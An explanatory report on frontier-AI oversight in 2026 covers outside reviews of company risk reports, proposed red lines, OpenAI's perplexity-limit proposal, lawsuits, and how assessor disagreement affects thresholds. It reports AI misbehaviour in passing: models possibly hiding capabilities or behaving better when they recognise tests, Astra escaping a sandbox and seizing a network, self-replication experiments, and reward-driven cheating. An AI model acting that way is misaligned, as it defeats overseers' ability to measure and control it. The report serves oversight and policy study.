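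The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported much stronger results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about the hardest range it had built so far. Zero Energy simulates a company's network, which its designers hardened without planting a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, both took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

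The institute considers this evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. Three conditions of the test affect how far it supports that:

- **The safeguards were off.** This is the right way to measure capability, because a Critical rating concerns what a model can do without them. It also means that the result does not apply directly to the public version, which refuses many requests.
- **Nobody was defending the network.** A company's security staff might notice an intruder and cut off its access. The test measured whether the models could defeat the network's built-in protections.
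- **A setup error gave the models extra access at the start.** They may therefore have skipped some of the work of getting in, which weakens the evidence that they can carry out an attack from beginning to end.

The test is mostly relevant to OpenAI's second condition for Critical, which is carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish. OpenAI's own evidence was weakest on complete attacks, so the institute's result is an important addition, although the setup error weakens it. The test adds little evidence that Astra can break into "many" critical systems, because Zero Energy is one network.

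This is still stronger confirmation than the companies usually get. The institute used its own range, whereas Irregular worked with OpenAI on the tests that OpenAI relied on in its system card. It is also much easier to agree on whether a model has taken over a network than on whether a risk is acceptable. But even the institute probably needed OpenAI's cooperation, since outsiders normally cannot switch off a commercial model's safeguards. It also reported three months after OpenAI had announced the rating and released GPT-6 Astra, too late to affect that decision.

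### The same verdict for different reasons

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the catastrophic risks from its models. The company rated the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic had rated it "very low" in its previous report.

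Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight quite different claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Another is that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all its behaviour without anyone having noticed. A third is that Anthropic's protections would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model turned out to be misaligned in a known way or only in particular situations.

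METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers also gave "low" as their best guess of the risk, mainly because they judged that the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

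The two verdicts match, but they could come apart as soon as Anthropic builds a more capable model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is able to cause one, that would try to, and whose safeguards fail. With invented numbers, a company and a reviewer might reason like this:

| | Able to | Would try to | Safeguards fail | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% |
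| Reviewer, current model | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Company, next model | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Reviewer, next model | 100% | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The company and the outside reviewer both put the risk from the current model at 0.1%. If the next model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, the company's estimate doubles to 0.2%, while the reviewer's rises a hundredfold to 10%. Someone who saw only the matching estimates for the current model could not have predicted this difference.

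The doubt about Anthropic's methods matters just as much. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a method returns "low" for 95% of the safe models and 80% of the dangerous ones. A "low" result then reduces the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 8.6%. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in March, in its review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. Anthropic shares this concern to some extent. Its August report lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

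Arguments that rely on safeguards can also fail unnoticed. According to the commentary on the August report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after it discovered a gap in its filters that had lasted eleven months. During those months, an outsider who accepted Anthropic's description of the filters would have made the same mistake as Anthropic.

Two "low" verdicts are also weaker evidence of reliability than they seem if nearly all ratings are "low" or "very low", because ratings would then often match by chance.

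METR does not always accept the company's conclusion. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research "very low", but METR found in its May *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR's criticism was of the argument, so the risk could still have been very low.

### What reviewers may see and publish

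SaferAI graded public documents, which required no one's permission. METR's reviews depend on Anthropic, which chooses what to show METR and has had varying control over what METR publishes.

The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they had no separate evidence to check its facts against. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some details after Anthropic's feedback but none of its conclusions.

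METR had much better access for its November work on how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, and it drew on extensive private data. This time Anthropic could remove any non-public information, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some deletions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

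So readers could follow METR's whole argument when it had seen little, but had to take much of it on trust when it had seen a lot. A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the deletions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the full version, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it "a trade-off". Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research would help competitors. But a company could give the same reason to hide an embarrassing finding, and the committee has no way to tell whether Anthropic is doing so.

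In October 2026, the month before METR published that work, Anthropic began letting six METR staff use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors do, and gave them desks and company hardware. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses they publish, according to the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Giving up a veto is progress, but the November review shows that a reviewer that is free to publish its conclusions may still have to leave out most of the evidence.

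### Whether the reviewers are independent

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this arrangement in September, he compared it to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that, under the rules for accountants, people who had lived with or dated those they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

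METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. A reviewer trying to please Anthropic would hardly have called the company's report "far from adequate" or suggested that the company had crossed a threshold. But none of those findings forced Anthropic to stop anything, so they don't show how METR would behave if a harsh verdict could block a release and end METR's access. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger, because Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

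Even an independent reviewer would lack agreed methods. An accountant checks a company's books against established accounting rules. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that a reviewer could clearly confirm or refute. It is also hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. She therefore considers it premature to talk of "auditing". If she is right, publishing the evidence matters more than who reviews it, because other researchers could then develop better methods.

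In September 2026, companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the accord, six of them have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, whose frameworks SaferAI also graded, are not among them.

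The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Each company hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy, as in ordinary accounting. The auditors may be most useful on narrow factual questions, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised or monitored the models it said it monitored. Two auditors with the same records should usually agree on the answers. Whether the remaining risk is acceptable is much harder to audit, especially when the company has never defined how much risk it will accept.

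### Influence without a veto

The findings of SaferAI, METR and the UK institute do not oblige a company to change a rating or delay a model. The EU's AI Office can order changes because it is a regulator.

Reviewers can still influence companies. During METR's first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report, and both documents changed along the way. METR (2026) published its review of the February report in two versions, the second covering changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. Such revisions are good for the quality of the reports, but they make the two sides look more independent and more in agreement than they were at first. Because METR also published the original review, readers can see where the two disagreed before they talked.

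Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold five days after METR published a finding that the company had plausibly crossed it. Anthropic gave other grounds, so METR's finding may have had no effect. But it would have been awkward for Anthropic to keep saying "not crossed" for long after a reviewer with that much access had publicly disagreed.

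## Proposals for red lines shared by companies and states

Outside reviewers can embarrass a company but cannot stop it, and a company that stops on its own may fall behind its competitors. An enforced red line that bound every developer would address both problems. Scientists, companies and campaigners have proposed several since 2024, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began arguing in public about how to measure one.

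### Beijing, Seoul and the Global Call

In March 2024, 24 experts signed a statement in Beijing at the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, they included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who have all won the Turing Award for computer science, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

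- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm
- be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other four lines

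The signatories left enforcement to national regulators and international cooperation, and wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross a red line. Senior Chinese officials who heard the proposal were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes a further meeting in Venice that September, where the scientists worked on enforcement. No government appears to have put the five red lines into law.

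A model has probably crossed at least one of the Beijing red lines since. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyberattack capability in September 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute later watched it take over a hardened network without human help. Nobody lost money in that test, and the public version of Astra refuses many such requests, but the Beijing line concerns what a system can do. OpenAI released the model anyway, and the Beijing signatories had no power to object.

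Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made their own promises at a summit in Seoul. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, said in its press release that each company would publish a framework explaining when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". If a company could not keep risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The law firm Freshfields points out in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each company decides what is intolerable. It also decides whether its own model has reached that point.

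Many of the companies published frameworks, but SaferAI found that these mostly failed to define what the companies would not tolerate. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments and then, in February 2026, dropped its implied promise to pause. Critics could call that a breach of the Seoul promise, and Anthropic could answer that it has never judged the risk from its models intolerable. The commitments don't appoint anyone to settle the dispute.

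In a separate agreement in Seoul, 27 nations promised to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended without agreed thresholds.

More than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to governments but suggests candidates, including uses such as giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and abilities such as self-replication. It also suggests that an independent body should oversee compliance.

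With less than four weeks left, governments had announced no such agreement. The closest thing to one in the United States is the White House accord of September 2026, which is voluntary and covers six companies. That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the UN Security Council to adopt shared standards for the most advanced AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

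### Launching a missile and copying a file

The ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is about as clear as a red line on AI use can be. An inspector would check compliance by reading a country's launch procedures to see whether a program can send the order without a person. Two inspectors with the same documents would nearly always agree, but no nuclear power is likely to let them see those documents. When the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, they arranged no inspections.

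Suppose an officer has four minutes to accept or reject an AI system's recommendation and has accepted every one so far. Even with full access, inspectors would have difficulty telling whether the officer makes the decision in practice or only formally. They could learn more from exercises in which the system sometimes gives a bad recommendation, by counting how often officers reject it. Somebody would still have to choose how many rejections are enough.

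Self-replication is a harder case because people disagree about what counts as self-replication. In December 2024, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University announced that two open models had crossed this red line. They put each model on a computer that held its files and told it to make a working copy of itself. One succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%.

Whether that counts depends on how an assessor reads the line:

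| Observation | Able to copy itself? | Without human approval and assistance? |
|---|---|---|
| On instruction, a model copies files it already has and starts the copy | Yes, on a broad reading | No, people supplied the files and gave the order |
| On instruction, it steals its own files, rents a server and runs there | Yes | It needed no help, but it had an order |
| It does the same without an instruction | Yes | Yes |

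The last observation would convince nearly everyone, but by then a copy would be running outside anyone's control. A test that gives earlier warning has to rely on the first two observations, which are easier to dispute. The result also depends on the developer's security, because a model that cannot reach its own files cannot copy them. The same model might therefore cross the line at one company but not at another with better security.

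### OpenAI suggests perplexity

On 6 September 2026, days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for coordinated limits. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce mandatory safety standards. On 22 November he proposed that developers measure progress by comparing their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly harness that intelligence.

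A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose two models read "The court blocked it", with each word as one token:

| | The | court | blocked | it | All four multiplied | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/256 | 4 |
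| Model B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/64 | 2.83 |

For N tokens, the formula is:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

Model A's perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely words. Model B predicted the text better, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is 1.39 for model A and 1.04 for model B.

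On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a policy proposal based on the idea. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Constantin reports that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. They had been much more doubtful about stopping superintelligence in 2023, when they and Sutskever warned in *Governance of superintelligence* that it would take something like "a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

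Perplexity has advantages over computing power, the measure used in several earlier proposals. Keep the Future Human, a policy proposal, gives the example of a US request to stop any training run above 10^27 operations. But Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26. The request would therefore not have affected them. A perplexity limit would reflect better algorithms as well as bigger computers. Perplexity has also stayed informative while many benchmarks became too easy, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

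A fixed limit on pretraining loss might not last long. Using scores OpenAI published for 13 models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the earlier rate, developers would take more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the loss of the best current model, but at the later rate they would take less than four months.

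The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss may have produced the acceleration, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI acknowledges that its test used only a small amount of text, all from its own code. According to the post, Ord is probably wrong.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

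His main objection is that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers reward success. This can greatly improve its ability to write code or solve scientific problems without changing the loss of the pretrained model it started from. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. The last column applies an imaginary limit of 0.89:

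| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score | Result under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | Allowed |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | Allowed |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | Allowed |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | Blocked |

The limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

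Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. In the example with two models, if a developer's software split "The court blocked it" into eight tokens instead of four, and model A still gave the whole text a probability of 1/256, its perplexity would fall from 4 to 2 (the eighth root of 256), although it predicted the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that, but a company could still make its model look weaker by choosing harder text. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights. A shared limit would need a shared test, which somebody would have to keep secret so that companies could not train on it.

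Kaplan's third worry is that a limit covering only pretraining could give companies an incentive to train smaller models and then use much more reinforcement learning. That could be less safe, because a model rewarded for results may learn to get them by cheating. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that developers could find better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance quickly once it was relaxed.

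Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue if pretraining were capped. Among downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as at the frontier of open models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore cut the speed of progress by about half. Ivanov treats this as the most a cap could achieve and is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies. Under a cap, those companies would have every reason to put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

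Halving the speed would still help a lot if companies used the time to improve their safeguards. Pretraining also matters more now than it did when o3 was new. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, but has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3. Kaplan's examples are strong evidence against relying on loss alone, but weaker evidence against using it as one of several limits. Pachocki said he wanted to combine loss with "other measurements".

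Kaplan proposes a measure of capability after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. These indicators come closer to the actual dangers than perplexity does, but they are harder to measure. Two engineers with the same model and the same text should get the same perplexity, whereas experts have already disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for faster research.

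Neither yardstick measures how far a model exceeds human ability. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that language models were already better than humans at guessing the next word. Those models still could not do most office jobs. A limit on how far AI may surpass human ability would therefore need some other comparison with people, such as how long a skilled person takes to do the same work.

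OpenAI's post also doesn't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh on the idea, since an agreed test and a credible inspector could make it a real constraint. But without an inspector, each company would go past a limit when it judged its own safeguards good enough, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already lets OpenAI do.

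### Who should decide

OpenAI's leaders say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. They do not explain how society would do it.

Companies have the best information because they know what their unreleased models can do and can run tests that outsiders cannot afford. OpenAI and Anthropic have just published data that no regulator had forced them to share. But companies earn money from the models they would have to stop, and they also try to influence the rules. When OpenAI published policy ideas in April 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI praised its suggestions on auditing and incident reports. He also pointed out that OpenAI executives were leading lobbying efforts with a political group that favours industry-friendly policies, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026).

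Regulators can bind all the companies in their territory at once, which removes much of each company's fear of losing to a less careful rival. Voters can also replace the politicians who appoint regulators. Regulators usually know less than the companies, though their power to demand documents and test models helps. Competition between governments is a bigger difficulty. The Trump administration has so far declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of falling behind China, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

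Governments may not want the same red lines. Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* that advisers to the Chinese government want the state to set limits, partly to protect jobs, which none of the five Beijing lines mentions. At the Seoul summit, the head of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, argued for a narrower list of risks "intolerable to the international community".

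Scientists can write red lines that refer to something measurable, and researchers from rival countries agreed on five in Beijing. But these scientists are unelected, and they differ widely on how large the danger is. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, depending on how the question was worded. A small panel's verdict would depend heavily on its members, as it did when three psychiatrists rated chatbot replies.

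That survey also shows why estimating a risk is different from accepting it. The median researcher put the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment within 100 years at 5%. That is about five in 10,000 a year if spread evenly, which is five times the British nuclear regulators' limit for a member of the public, even ignoring the difference between one person dying and everyone dying. A researcher could still think the risk worth taking because AI might cure diseases, but expertise in machine learning gives nobody special authority to accept that risk for other people.

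The best argument for letting the public set the tolerance for AI risk is that the public would bear that risk. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% wanted superhuman AI either never built or not built until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this outcome, and "proven safe" is an easy condition to support, though no assessor could prove that the risk is zero. Pollsters rarely ask what probability of catastrophe people would accept for a given benefit, and answers about such tiny probabilities might not be very stable. An American poll also leaves out most of the people a global catastrophe would affect.

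These groups could divide the work. Elected governments could decide how much risk is acceptable after consulting the public, scientists could turn that limit into tests, and inspectors with access to the companies could decide whether a model had exceeded it. Aviation already works roughly this way. The arrangement would still depend on the tests matching the limit and on rival governments accepting the same inspectors.

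### Asking a court to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, which is a harm to the public's health or enjoyment of life.

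Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. They would be very different to judge:

| Alleged practice | What a judge would need |
|---|---|
| Deploying systems that hack other people's computers | Records of incidents, some of which the companies have already admitted |
| Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control | Test results, and a view on whether an escape from a test counts |
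| AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves | A way to tell this from engineers using AI to write code |
| Deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks | An estimate of the risk and a limit to compare it with |
| Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence | A definition of either |

The complaint makes up for some of the missing measurements by quoting the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said there is roughly a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". His remark is useful evidence that the companies knew of the danger, but it does not show how much of the 25% comes from any one defendant, or how much an order against five companies would reduce it.

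A court has some advantages over the other candidates. It can compel a company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath, and the companies did not choose the judge. An order against all five would also stop any of them from gaining on the other four. But it would not cover developers in China, and a judge has no more technical training than a legislator. California also requires private plaintiffs under this law to show that they themselves lost money or property. California courts have often decided whether a practice is unfair by weighing its harm against its usefulness. A judge who did that here would be setting a risk tolerance for everybody, though the only parties to the case would be four nonprofits and five companies.

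Several states have asked for narrower orders. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to stop the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Florida's request leaves the technical judgement to the overseers and is probably easier for a court to grant than a ban on superintelligence. The request was still pending in mid-November. The day after the nonprofits filed their complaint, neither the companies nor the court had responded to it.

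Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, according to Bot Mutiny. Such legal risk may be one reason Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, has each company adopt the common limits individually. Companies could face legal action for agreeing among themselves to hold back. A government order requiring them all to do so would remove most of that risk.

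## What assessor disagreement means for red lines based on capability

A court or regulator enforcing a limit on what AI models can do would need somebody to decide whether a particular model had exceeded it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sensibly recommends that such limits be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether any company's threshold, or any proposed red line, meets that standard.

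### The missing experiment

The test would be easy to design. Several teams would independently use the same framework, such as OpenAI's, to decide whether the same model was Critical, High or neither.

Most studies of agreement asked people to classify uses of AI under EU law or to rate possible harms, not to assess capability. Three experts classifying uses reached a kappa of 0.49, and agreement on harms was barely better than chance. These results are a good reason not to assume that assessors of capability would agree. But the figures don't apply directly to capability, because the people in these studies mostly read short descriptions, while an assessor of capability has test results.

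The closest public case dates from November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government testing bodies, had its American, British and Singaporean members run the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model. On a set of school maths problems, where every question has a correct answer, their scores differed by more than five percentage points. The teams compared code and traced the gap to differences in how they extracted the model's final answers and how much they let it write. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

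On a reading test, the three institutes deliberately gave the model different instructions, and it scored 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100. The institutes were comparing methods rather than applying a framework, so there was no threshold. If there had been one at 80, one government would have declared it crossed and two would not. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found only three published joint exercises by this network, the latest from July 2025.

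OpenAI and Irregular reported different results for Astra on hardened targets, which comes closer to a case of two assessors judging the same model by the same description. One of Irregular's browser challenges ran with the sandbox, a layer that confines malicious code, turned off. Irregular noted that a complete attack would also have to escape the sandbox, and OpenAI saw Astra do so in its own test. But Irregular ran different tests and gave no verdict under OpenAI's framework, so the results don't show whether the two would have agreed on the rating.

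*AgentStripes* (2026) rates the maturity of AI agents from dossiers of evidence and compares the verdicts of different panels of judges. Agreement on whether an item could be assessed at all had a kappa of 0.79 when panels used the same dossier and 0.57 when they used different ones. For the capabilities an agent needs to reach a higher level, the figures were 0.81 and 0.29. If the same holds for capability thresholds, assessors may disagree more because they collect different evidence than because they interpret it differently.

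### Which causes of disagreement carry over

People who judged uses of AI disagreed for at least five reasons: missing information, vague wording, different expectations, different values, and inconsistency in individual people's own judgments.

Vague wording is nearly as much of a problem for red lines based on capability. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), companies often fail to specify whether a cyberattack threshold applies to a model used by a novice or by an expert. A model that can break into a hardened network only with an expert's guidance would cross the threshold only if it covers expert use. Stelling and colleagues also report that OpenAI's framework doesn't detail the criteria its Safety Advisory Group uses to make decisions.

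Someone judging a capability may not know what the model could do with better instructions, better tools or more attempts, just as someone judging a chatbot may not know who uses it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* reports that when outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta had been wrong to think that its own low scores ruled out danger.

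Assessors' expectations about people matter for only some thresholds. An assessor can judge whether a model breaks into a network on its own without predicting what any user will do. But to judge whether a model helps novices make weapons, the assessor has to estimate how much further they would get with it. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), people with little training wrote attack plans with and without a model's help. Experts then scored the plans, partly by estimating the chance that each would cause mass casualties. Nobody can check such an estimate, so two experts could differ widely without either being shown to be wrong.

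The Amazon study also shows how much the choice of criterion matters. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions across weapon types. But when the researchers asked whether it materially improved plans compared with public tools, they confirmed an improvement only for radiological weapons. Two assessors with the same data could therefore reach opposite verdicts on biological weapons if one judged the quality of the instructions and the other judged the improvement over public tools.

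Differences in values usually have little effect on whether assessors judge that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Whether a model can produce a working exploit, for example, doesn't depend on how anyone weighs privacy against public safety. Values do affect decisions about where to set the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough for release.

Inconsistency is easier to deal with in automated tests, because testers can run a model again but can't get a series of fresh opinions from the same psychiatrist, or from the executive who makes the final decision. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the network's July 2025 exercise, one model solved 45 of 79 hacking tasks in some attempts but failed them in others. Uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled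 off.

### A simple model of assessor error

A small calculation shows how errors of this kind affect a red line. It is an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that each assessor's estimate of a model's capability is the true capability plus a random error:

estimate = true capability + error

The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero with standard deviation s, so about two-thirds of estimates fall within s of the truth. An assessor declares the line crossed when their estimate is above it.

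Take an AI model whose true capability is half of s above the line. One assessor misses the crossing 31% of the time. With three independent assessors, the result depends on how they combine their judgements:

| Rule | Misses a model 0.5 s above the line | Gives a false alarm for a model 0.5 s below it |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor | 31% | 31% |
| Majority of three | 23% | 23% |
| Average of three estimates | 19% | 19% |
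| Any one of three can trigger | 3% | 67% |

If each of three assessors has a 31% chance of missing a model that has crossed the line, the chance that all three miss it is 0.31 × 0.31 × 0.31, or 3%. A majority vote also fails when exactly two miss it, which raises its chance of failure to 23%. Letting any one assessor stop a model reduces that chance to 3%, but would also stop two-thirds of models that are below the line.

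Averaging the panel's estimates is a slightly better way to be cautious than letting any one assessor trigger action. If the panel acts on any average above a trigger set 0.59 s below the line, it still misses only 3%, but the false alarm rate falls from 67% to 56%. Averaging uses the size of each estimate, which a vote discards. Letting any one assessor trigger action still has practical advantages, since it works when assessors give only a yes or no, and a company would have to win over all three to avoid action.

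Real capability tests don't quite fit the assumption that errors are as often too high as too low. A weak test can easily make a model look less capable than it is, as Meta's did. It is harder for a test to overstate a model's ability, although leaked answers or a scoring bug can cause this. If one team gets a working exploit and two teams fail, for example, the average of their results is a poor summary. The success should count for more than the two failures because it proves that the model can produce an exploit.

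### How far below the line to act

Half of the time, a single assessor misses a model that is exactly at the line. If the assessor's errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, an estimate is more than 1.64 s too low only 5% of the time. Reducing misses to 5% therefore takes a safety margin of 1.64 s, which means acting on any estimate higher than 1.64 s below the line. Reducing them to 1% takes a margin of 2.33 s.

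A margin causes many false alarms. With a margin of 1.64 s, a model whose true capability is one s below the line still triggers action 74% of the time. Companies that add safeguards because they "cannot rule out" a capability accept a similar risk of false alarms.

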